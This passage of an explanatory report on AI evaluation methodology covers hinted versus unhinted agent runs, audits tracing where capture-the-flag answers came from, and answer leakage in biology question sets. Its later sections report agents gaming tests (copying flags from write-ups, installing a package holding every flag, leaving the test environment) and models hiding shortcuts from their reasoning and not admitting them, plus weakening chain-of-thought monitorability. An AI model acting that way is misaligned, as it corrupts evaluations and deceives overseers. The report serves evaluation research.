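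Another problem arises when every milestone run fails. Phuong and colleagues gave two Gemini models a four-step task called "Implement paper", and each model failed all ten runs at every step. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues reanalysed these results in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* to estimate how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

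The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the forty failures are enough to certify 169 attempts at individual steps, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, they are enough to certify only 10.

An agent that succeeds at each step 8.8% of the time would still fail forty times in a row about one time in forty, so the record cannot be used to rule out that rate at this confidence level. If the agent must restart after any failure, its chance of passing all four steps in one try is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, and it needs some 166 complete tries to have a 1% chance of at least one success. Saved progress works like a hint that the agent has earned for itself, because it then needs only four successes in total, and the chance of getting them within eleven attempts is already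 above 1%.

Even these figures depend on two assumptions that the forty runs did not test. The prepared states must be at least as favourable as those the agent would reach itself, and there must be no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the underestimates found by Højmark and colleagues cast doubt on these assumptions.

### Replacing a hint with search

An agent can sometimes do without a hint by guessing. Suppose the hint is one entry from a list of N, and a program can check whether a run succeeded. An agent that picks an entry at random before each run will pick the right one 1/N of the time. If it succeeds with probability s when it has the right entry, it succeeds with probability at least s/N overall. The hint therefore reduces the expected number of attempts by at most a factor of N, or log₂ N bits.

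In BountyBench, agents earned about twice as much in bounties when told the category of weakness. Because fewer than 1,000 categories exist, Zhang and colleagues compare supplying the category to spending more computation on the search. By the argument above, the category supplies at most about 10 bits of information. At an assumed $10 per run, trying every category once on one program would cost up to $10,000. A government could easily pay that, so a low score without the category is only weak evidence that a program is safe from government attackers.

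The hint's value could be lower, since a sensible attacker would start with common categories. BountyBench's flaws fall into only 27 categories, and naming the right one of 27 supplies at most 4.8 bits. But knowing which 27 to try is itself a hint about the benchmark. Anthropic's search with Mythos similarly tried every option in place of a hint when it sent a separate agent to each file instead of telling one agent which file was flawed.

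The argument fails when nobody can check success without much effort, because a person then has to sort through the false alarms. BountyBench can confirm a discovery by running the exploit against a repaired version of the program, but someone looking for an unknown flaw has no repaired version. Some successes, such as a crash, are still easy to recognise, but recognising others requires knowing what the program is supposed to allow.

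This method also fails for detailed hints. A line number in a program of 390,000 lines is worth up to 18.6 bits, and trying every line at $10 per run would cost $3.9 million. If each word of a 24-word description were a free choice among 1,000, the description could be worth about 240 bits, and no budget would cover the search. Real descriptions are far more predictable, but nobody can list all the plausible ones.

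Failed attempts use computation and can have other drawbacks, such as alerting the defenders of a live system. If the agent cannot exploit the flaw even with the right entry, then s is zero and searching the list achieves nothing.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) consider the extreme case of a solver with a perfect checker. The solver could try every possible answer until one passed, so it would need no knowledge, only time that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They argue that, for such tasks, the value of what a system has learned is the time it saves. They call systems that succeed by brute force "savants" and propose judging intelligence by success per unit of time or computation. Reports of an unhinted score should therefore include the number of attempts and the budget.

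### Dividing the credit

A success generally can't be split into a percentage due to the hint and a percentage due to the agent, because it may need both. For example, an agent might succeed half the time with a hint and never without it, while a null agent fails even with the hint. Those successes can't be divided between the hint and the agent, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

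The invented table of two agents gives a less extreme case. Going from the weaker agent without the hint (1%) to the stronger agent with it (60%) adds 59 points. How much of this the hint appears to contribute depends on the order of the changes:

| Order | Credit to the hint | Credit to greater ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hint first, then the stronger agent | 54 points | 5 points |
| Stronger agent first, then the hint | 40 points | 19 points |
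| Average of the two orders | 47 points | 12 points |

The hint's share is 92% in one order and 68% in the other. The rows differ by 14 points because the hint helps the weaker agent more, which statisticians call an interaction. If the two effects added up, the rows would be identical.

A more capable agent may gain more or less from a hint than a weaker one. In the picture puzzles described earlier, weaker models gained less from the rule hint because they could not apply it. An agent that already succeeds without a hint has nothing to gain. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) tested hints from a language model on agents learning by trial and error in simple simulated environments. In the easiest environment, agents scored 100% with or without hints. In a harder one, their success rate rose from 74.2% to 75.0%, and the largest gains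 came in the hardest. A hint is probably most valuable to an agent that can use the information but would not have found it alone.

The last row of the table is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across all possible orders of joining. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody has to choose an order.

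If two paragraphs of a prompt both name the flawed file, deleting only one changes nothing, so a test that removes one paragraph at a time would give neither any credit. Shapley averaging instead splits the credit between them. *SkillShapley* (2026) compared such methods on blocks of instructions supplied to agents. Across three tasks, removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values reduced performance fastest.

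Even with averaging, the hint's share of the credit depends on other choices. Measured in points, the hint gets 47 of 59, or 80%. Measured in bits, the same four success rates give it 3.7 of 5.9, or 62%. Choosing a different weaker agent would also change the figures. In the case where the agent never succeeds without the hint, Shapley averaging still gives the agent half the credit, which could wrongly suggest that the agent can sometimes succeed alone.

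Shares can also be negative. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divided agents' success among modules for functions such as reasoning and action, and found that some modules had negative values in some weaker models. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components and found that the interference between components reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A share calculated for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

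Publishing the success rate for every combination is safer and lets readers make the comparison they need. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers rarely separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's, and varies the two independently on the same tasks. The drawback is that each additional component that can be present or absent doubles the number of combinations to test.

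### How many tasks a comparison needs

A comparison between hinted and unhinted runs should use the same tasks in both conditions. Some tasks are much harder than others, and pairing prevents those differences from obscuring the effect of the hint. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of pass-or-fail tasks required. Let δ be the change in success rate that the evaluator wants to detect, and d the fraction of tasks whose result differs between the two conditions. The formula can then be written as

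n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ².

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose a hint raises success from 20% to 30%. It turns failure into success on 12% of tasks and success into failure on 2%, so d is 0.14 and δ is 0.10. The evaluator needs

7.85 × (0.14 − 0.01) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 102 tasks,

or 204 runs. With different tasks in the two conditions, the same comparison would take about 290 tasks in each, or 580 runs.

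Some of an agent's results change between runs for reasons unrelated to the hint. If 18% of tasks improved and 8% got worse, the effect would still be 10 points, but the evaluator would need 196 tasks to detect it. Repeating each task reduces this noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5.

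Detecting small effects requires large benchmarks. Kotawala calculates that detecting the difference between 60% and 65% takes 1,028 tasks when the correlation between the paired results is 0.30. Three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala examined can lead users to 515, about half the right number. They return a figure meant for two separate groups, and users who then apply the usual correction for pairing leave out the variation in one of the groups.

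BountyBench tests agents on 40 software flaws. If a hint made results worse on 4% of tasks, a benchmark of that size could reliably detect the hint's effect only if it raised the overall success rate by about 22 percentage points or more. Several flaws in one program are also less informative than the same number in separate programs, because an agent that understands the program may find them all.

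Showing that a hint helps one agent more than another is even harder. In the invented table, the hint adds 54 points for the weaker agent and 40 for the stronger. Suppose the hint never turns a success into a failure, and its effects on the two agents are independent from task to task. The variances of the per-task effects are then 0.54 − 0.54² = 0.248 and 0.40 − 0.40² = 0.240, and the variance of their difference is the sum, 0.488. Confirming the 14-point difference would take 7.85 × 0.488 ÷ 0.14², or about 196 tasks, with each agent attempting every task once with the hint and once without.

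## Can the record of a run show where the answer came from?

Comparing runs with and without a hint can take hundreds of runs, and the evaluator has to know what the hint is before removing it. Another approach is to read the record of a run. Evaluation software normally logs every command an agent gives, the result, and often the reasoning the model writes. An auditor can look for the first place where the answer appears and work out whether it came from the agent's own work, the prompt, the environment, an outside source or the model's memory.

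Capture-the-flag tasks suit this method because the answer is a distinctive string that a program can search for. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks.

### Following the flag

The CTF-ABACUS system first arranges each run as a chronological sequence of steps. Each step is one action and what the agent saw as a result. A language model then labels each step with its phase of the attack, such as gathering information, analysing weaknesses or exploiting them.

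The verdict depends mainly on two events, the flag's first appearance and the first step that genuinely exploits the target. A program finds the flag by searching the log, but no simple search can find the exploiting step, so a model has to judge which one it is. If the flag comes from the target after that step, the system calls the run a genuine solve. If the flag comes from the target with no exploiting step before it, the task probably left the flag exposed. If the flag appears only in the agent's reasoning, a person reads the run and decides whether the agent derived, remembered or guessed it.

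The agents recovered 1,056 flags. (Some of the counts below are worked out from published percentages.)

| Where the flag first appeared | Verdict | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| On the target, after an exploiting act | Genuine solve | 770 |
| On the target, with no exploiting act before it | Exposed | 151 |
| In the agent's reasoning | Derived | 115 |
| In the agent's reasoning | Recalled from training | 9 |
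| In an outside source | Looked up | 8 |
| In the agent's reasoning | Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 |

An executed attack supported 72.9% of the flags, and a derivation checked by a person supported another 10.9%. The remaining 16.2% had neither, mostly because agents came across exposed flags while looking around. The usual problem was therefore a badly sealed task rather than a published solution.

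The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on one benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models, so an evaluator can't fix this just by deleting the faulty ones. On 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, some models executed an attack and others got the flag without one.

When Milner and colleagues credited only flags backed by execution, the models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. This rule is strict, because an agent that decodes a cipher in its reasoning has done the work even if no tool output confirms it. All six models solved one challenge this way but received no credit. Of the 286 flags that lost credit, the models had derived 115 through reasoning. Counting those as successes would reduce the average fall from about 21 points to about 12.

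### Checking the judges

A quicker audit would look only at the command that produced the flag. Milner and colleagues built a keyword detector that did this, and it raised an alarm on 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of the flags backed by execution. The ratio used earlier for vulnerability reports is 29.0 ÷ 28.2, or 1.03, so an alarm is almost worthless as evidence. The same command, such as one that lists the readable text in a program, may be a sensible part of an analysis or may simply print an exposed flag, and an auditor has to read what came before it to tell which.

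Summaries of whole runs did little better. Agents wrote a program to solve the challenge in 35.7% of recoveries backed by execution and 12.2% of unsupported ones, but many legitimate runs contain no such program. The best single feature scored 0.617 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

So the method needs judges that can follow a sequence of events. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every usable run, which makes any bias toward agents from a judge's own family easier to notice. Security researchers then re-judged 92 cases without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7% of the exposed-flag verdicts, though these percentages imply a sample of only 15 or 30 exposed flags.

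Errors at these rates would not change the main result much. About 50 of the 770 genuine solves would become exposed flags and about 20 exposed flags would become genuine solves, which would lower the share backed by execution from 72.9% to about 70%.

A more serious limitation is that an agent may remember a published solution and then carry it out. The flag would come from the target after a real attack, so CTF-ABACUS would record a genuine solve. The nine recalled flags cover only cases where the agent remembered the flag itself, so they give little indication of how often agents remember the method.

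### Copied and remembered answers

Logs are the most convincing evidence of where an answer came from when the agent had no way of doing the task. In one of the audited runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed to examine and found only empty files. It then called the challenge "well-known" and wrote down the correct flag. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' public write-up and took the flag from there. The broken connections had accidentally turned both tasks into partial-input baselines, because the target was missing and a correct flag had to come from another source.

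Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran an agent with and without a web search tool on 180 old competition challenges, using three models. Web access raised its success rate from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of what Lee and colleagues call cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a published write-up. For one challenge, the agent installed a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark.

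The gain is 62 more solved challenges across the three models, so copying could account for all of it. But the agent might have solved some of those challenges without copying, and web access also has legitimate uses, since human competitors routinely look up techniques. In one run, the agent read general tutorials and then found the flag on its own. The agent without web access also solved that challenge.

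NIST's search of its own evaluation records found much less copying. It gave three model reviewers the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, and people then confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, NIST found GPT-5 using an online solution three times and o3 once. Agents had also found a solution string left by mistake in a configuration file. A different shortcut was more common on another cyber benchmark, where agents crashed the target server by generic means instead of exploiting the intended flaw. According to NIST, at least 4.8% of the runs on that benchmark succeeded this way.

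NIST's figure of at least 0.3% for Cybench and the 31.0% that Milner and colleagues found measure different things. NIST counted successful look-ups as a share of all runs, while Milner and colleagues counted every kind of unsupported flag as a share of the flags recovered. Their audit found only eight look-ups across all four benchmarks. The agent in the CTFusion study probably copied more because it began each task with a web search.

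Agents have occasionally left their test environment to look for answers, so a log kept only inside the environment may be incomplete.

Memory leaves even less evidence in a log. To look for its effects, Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions, whose challenges had no published solutions yet. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of old ones from 2017 to 2023. Competition ratings suggest that the two sets were about equally hard, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty.

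In another test, the agent was told not to use its training knowledge or direct information about the challenge. With two models, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Some of the lost successes may have come from remembered solutions, but the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", so it may have discouraged ordinary skill as well. A model may also be unable to tell where its ideas come from.

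A more thorough precaution is to use flaws that have no public solution. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested agents in five private software environments, which included real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had yet repaired. No agent could look up a solution to those flaws, but the researchers point out that relevant information may still have been in the training data.

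They also varied how much the agents knew. Hints about where to look in the source code raised repair scores in three of the five environments, by 0.11 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made no difference in the other two. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the hints improved one of nine repair attempts and left eight unchanged. Of seven attacks, one improved, two got worse and four stayed the same. This effect looks much weaker than in the public benchmarks described earlier, but the samples are tiny, and some of the paired attacks also differed in their settings. The study also can't isolate the effect of publication, because its public and private tasks differ in difficulty and scoring.

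### When a person supplies the key step

A person working with the agent can also supply the answer. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student competition in which teams used AI to capture flags and had to hand in their logs. The organisers identified eight invalid submissions in 2024 and 2025. In one kind, the log showed several sensible steps, but the final program just printed a flag already written into it. Nothing connected the earlier calculations to the flag, so the judges could not rule out that it came from a published solution.

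The organisers rejected other submissions because a person had helped too much. One agent was supposed to work autonomously, but during the run someone told it which weaknesses to exploit and how. It captured the correct flag, but the organisers rejected the run because they could not tell which steps it would have found alone. Their rule for autonomous entries let people design the agent beforehand and watch it work, but not steer it.

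In the main 2025 event, teams that openly combined human and agent work did best, solving an average of 7.7 challenges. Autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and people working directly with a model averaged 2.7. But the first group had only three teams and the second had two, and more skilled teams may have been more likely to build agents. The averages therefore can't show how much the agents contributed.

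### Do models say when they used a hint?

A log of actions shows what an agent did but not why. Many models also write out their reasoning, and if this were a complete account, an auditor could read it to find out which hints mattered. To test whether it is complete, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

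Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2023. They biased the prompt, for example by suggesting an answer or arranging the worked examples so the right option was always (A). These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

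Newer experiments vary the hint and where it appears. *Lie to Me* (2026) builds on Anthropic's six kinds of hint. One of its hints attributes the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another attributes it to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and a third moves the wrong answer to position (A). All six hints for a question point to the same wrong answer, so differences between hints cannot come from one wrong answer being more tempting than another. Some of the hints are more explicit than Anthropic's, which may make models follow and mention them more often. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

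*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted the hint in the model's own reasoning. One inserted passage was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer, for either a plausible or an outrageous reason. As the title indicates, such passages changed the models' answers without the models reporting the influence.

Agents are not much more forthcoming about shortcuts they find themselves. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to search the logs of its cyber tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model AISI analysed attempted some. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked about these actions, the models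 did not consistently admit them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions, because it decides how much to write.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that the planted-hint experiments gave too pessimistic a picture. A model needs no reasoning to copy a letter from a prompt, so its failure to mention such a hint is weak evidence about harder tasks. METR tested hints that took substantial reasoning to use, and the models almost always wrote that reasoning out. For example, if a hint gives the answer as the result of a long calculation, a model that cannot do the calculation without writing out the steps has to show them to use the hint.

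That argument is sound, but it covers fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives one of the results, which is that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

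The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links silent reasoning to some changes in model design and to how well a model predicts text after its initial training, which developers are always trying to improve. Later stages of training can also improve models' control over what their written reasoning contains. The OpenAI researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

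An agent that copies a flag from a website has to request the page, and the log records that request even if the model never mentions it. Remembering the flag requires no request, so an auditor who suspects memory has little to go on except what the model writes.

### Used or needed?

A log can prove that an agent took an answer from a particular page or file, but not that the agent needed to. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has evidence on both whether agents took answers and whether they needed them, for the same tasks. The researchers gave three open models 300 real software bugs, with three runs per bug in each condition. In some runs they switched off the network, and in others they told the agent to construct its own solution. The same three models then voted on whether each log showed a shortcut, such as downloading the published repair or writing it from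 memory.

| Model | Bugs fixed, usual prompt | Fixed with help from a shortcut | Bugs fixed, network off | Bugs fixed, told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The first two columns of results, and the last, come from runs with the network on.

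With the usual prompt, Qwen used a shortcut and fixed the bug in 72.1% of runs. If it had needed the shortcut in all of those runs, removing shortcuts would have cut its score from 89.6% to 17.5%. When told to work independently, it still fixed 76.9% of the bugs, and only 5.7 points of that score came from runs where the judges found a shortcut. In most cases, Qwen seems to have copied a repair it could have produced itself. An evaluator with only the logs from the usual prompt would have greatly underestimated what it could do alone.

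This conclusion relies on the judges, and people who checked Qwen's runs agreed with the judges 82.3% of the time on whether a shortcut had succeeded. The instruction may also have led agents to stop mentioning remembered code rather than to stop using it. A second benchmark suggests that telling agents to work independently does not greatly impair their performance. Shortcuts rarely helped there, contributing to a fix in at most 7.7% of runs, and the instruction changed scores by between −5.6 and +4.7 points.

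The ablation would also have been misleading without the logs. Switching off the network cut Qwen's score by 12.7 points, and an evaluator might have concluded that the remaining 76.9% was independent work. The logs show that Qwen attempted shortcuts in 91.0% of the runs without network access and that a shortcut contributed to a fix in 26.3% of them. Without the web, the agents turned to local files and memory. An ablation removes only the sources the evaluator has thought of, and logs can reveal others to remove.

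Only an ablation can show whether an agent would have succeeded without a source. When the source is memory, the closest substitute is to test the agent on a problem whose answer nobody knew when the model was trained.

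## Do biology question sets give away their own answers?

In biology, evaluators often want to measure what a model remembers, because they worry that it has learned facts that would help someone make a weapon. They can't publish a test of the most dangerous facts, so they ask about related but safer ones and treat the score as a proxy for knowledge of the dangerous ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known set of such questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions written by specialists.

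Researchers often use WMDP to test unlearning, which means training a model to forget hazardous material. They count a fall in the model's score as success. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) is a recent example. A model that has forgotten all the material should score 25% by guessing, but only if the answer options contain no clues.

The wording of the options can give away the answer. Suppose a question asks what a ribosome does and offers four options: "It stores fat", "It copies DNA", "It destroys old proteins" and "It joins amino acids into proteins, in the order that messenger RNA specifies". The last option is the most detailed, so it looks like the one the question writer took care to get right. A reader could pick it without knowing that the question was about ribosomes.

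### Picking the longest answer

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right. They had trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with texts about hazardous biology removed. To measure how much less the second group knew, they needed questions that a model couldn't answer by such tricks.

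They therefore ran a choices-only check, showing three other open models the options without the questions. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly. Guessing would produce about 20 such questions. If each model's successes were independent of the others', their actual scores would produce about 179. The models were evidently responding to something in those options. One of the three had a reported training cutoff three months before WMDP came out, so it probably had not memorised the test.

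Deleting the 405 questions left 868, which O'Brien and colleagues call the robust set. The published percentages imply that the three models would score 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on this set from the options alone, so the deletion removed most of the leak for these models. Other models may still find clues in the remaining options, as GPT-5.6 did in the Ukrainian law exam after Ovcharov had filtered it against a weaker model.

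Training can also uncover clues that prompting misses. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on only the answer options from various benchmarks. It scored 87% on a popular test of common sense and 93% on a version that other researchers had cleaned to remove such problems.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in version of WMDP-Bio. They give the model only the question, then calculate how likely it is to produce each of the four answers, adjusting for their length. The most likely answer counts as the model's choice. This prevents the model from comparing the options, although only those four answers are scored. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

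### What changed with the better questions

The table shows how the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models did on the multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Ordinary training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 33.9% |

On the full original test, the filtered model scores 16 points above chance and the unfiltered model scores 28 points above, so the filtered model seems to have kept more than half of the other's knowledge. But always picking the longest option, which requires no biology, beats the filtered model on this test. On the robust questions, the filtered model keeps just under half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. On the fill-in questions, the filtered models score at about chance, while the unfiltered model gets 36.3%. An evaluator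 with only the original test would conclude that filtering the training data removed much less knowledge than the fill-in version suggests.

The 405 shortcut questions do measure some knowledge, since removing biology texts from the training data cut the score on them by 16.5 points. As with the law exam, knowing the subject can help a model recognise a true statement without seeing the question.

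O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were just worse at taking multiple-choice tests. They gave both kinds of model extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects. Both kinds then scored about two points higher on the robust questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

The question format even affected which safeguard looked better. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which leaves the training data unchanged and scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text after training. Circuit breaking did better on the robust multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better on the fill-in ones. Similarly, one kind of attack on the filtered models' internal workings raised their multiple-choice scores but not their fill-in scores. The researchers suspect the attack taught the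 models how to handle multiple-choice questions rather than any biology.

The same filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Filtering the training data had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, so a low WMDP-Bio score is poor evidence of what a model can do when it can search the web.

### The same models in different formats

O'Brien and colleagues also tested other small open models. Chance is 25% in every column.

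| Model | All questions | Robust questions | Fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Deleting the shortcut questions lowers every score by 8 to 10 points and leaves the order unchanged. Removing the answer options, however, eliminates Gemma's 8-point lead over the unfiltered model and puts Tulu ahead of Llama.

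However, the fill-in scores may be too low. Chandak and colleagues compared several formats on mathematics problems, where software can check a freely written answer. They measured how well each format's verdicts agreed with the correct grading, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Format | What the model sees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fill-in | The question | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | The question and all the options | 0.26 |
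| Verification | The question and one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Answer matching | The question | 0.97 |

The fill-in format did worst, probably in part because it doesn't let the model reason before answering. This limitation matters more in mathematics than in recalling a fact about a virus, and the above-chance scores on WMDP-Bio show that the format picks up something. But a chance-level score in this format is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than it looks.

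In answer matching, the tested model writes an answer in its own words, and a second model decides whether it means the same as a reference answer. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters achieved an agreement of 0.97, while a model about 400 times larger reached only 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without the reference answer. Verification and answer matching put the tested model's accuracy at about 50% and 52%, but they often marked different questions as correct, so the average scores don't show how much the formats differ.

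Chandak and colleagues then applied answer matching to two sets of difficult questions from many subjects. Models' accuracy fell by over 20% on one set, which contained graduate-level science questions, and the ranking of models changed on both. But the researchers had to drop more than half of the questions because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. They also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

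### Selecting every true statement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) keeps the answer options but makes them less useful for guessing. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed it to measure practical advice rather than textbook facts. Each item presents a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted over 500 questions from their own experience. After other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, 322 remained.

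Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes items that each list four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no others. Random guessing on an item with six statements would succeed one time in 64, compared with one time in four on a four-option multiple-choice question.

The strict scoring also makes differences in accuracy look larger. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58%. If every item had six statements and each judgement were independent, those scores would correspond to getting about 78% and 91% of individual statements right. The model would still be clearly ahead, but by much less than the factor of 2.6 between the overall scores.

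Scores have risen steadily since OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% in 2025. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 reached 52.0% in April 2026 and beat every expert who had taken the test. Gaps of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its testing software, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

Even in this format, the model gets a list that contains the right explanation, which a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't have. SecureBio also has a set called World Class Biology, whose 96 questions require written answers. Graders check each answer for points it must contain and points it must not contain, so a model can't score well by mentioning everything. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, close to its VCT score, but the two sets contain different questions, so the similarity is not evidence about the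 effect of the format.

### When the question contains the plan

Removing the answer options still leaves the question, which may give away more than the options did. Before anyone can ask why an experiment failed, someone has to choose the experiment, run it and notice which details of the failure matter. Similarly, an expert who divides a long project into a hundred well-posed questions has already planned the project. A model that can answer all hundred may still be unable to write that plan, and a novice using the model may be unable to write it too.

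The chance of completing such a project is roughly

P(success) = P(asking every necessary question) × P(answering them all correctly).

A question set measures only how well the model answers questions, not whether a novice would think to ask them. Suppose a project depends on ten questions and the model answers each correctly 95% of the time. It will answer all ten correctly 60% of the time. If a novice thinks of each question 80% of the time, the chance of asking all ten is 11%, and the chance of success is about 6%. These rates are invented, and a real project can succeed despite some omissions, but the example shows that a model can score high on the questions while a novice using it has a low chance of completing the project.

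Question writers can also make a task harder than it would be in practice. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, discuss a test in which models must find errors that the question writers inserted into published laboratory protocols. A real user could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on biology benchmarks is a good sign, but that a high score is very hard to interpret.

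SecureBio responds to the objection about plans by arguing that tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert advice is needed. It grants that asking VCT's questions takes some expertise. But a model that can answer them might also be able to work out which ones to ask. This is plausible, and giving the model a goal without the questions would test it.

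### Starting from a goal

SecureBio's ABLE evaluation tests whether a model can design a protein with specialised AI tools. The first of its nine tasks gives the model a high-level goal and asks it to write the whole procedure, while the other eight give it particular steps to carry out. Comparing the two kinds of task could show whether a model can plan as well as it executes. However, SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 declared a refusal in every run of the planning task, though it often then offered an alternative that met many of the grading criteria. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how well it can plan. Some of the later tasks also start from files that the evaluators prepared, so success on all nine would not show that a model could complete the whole design process from start to finish.

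A conversation between one of SecureBio's experts and GPT-5.5 slightly supports SecureBio's reply. The expert described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the expert knew of, so it could not have copied the plan from that study. But this is only one case, and the samples and the aim narrowed the choice of experiments.

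In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, experts and a group of the company's science fellows each tried to develop a harmful scenario from an open-ended brief. The experts judged most of their scenarios feasible. The fellows' plans were only marginally feasible, even though the model had contributed substantially to them. The fellows also found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. This suggests that the model does not yet supply all the expertise that a well-posed question contains. The comparison is loose because the groups were small and the experts rated their own scenarios.

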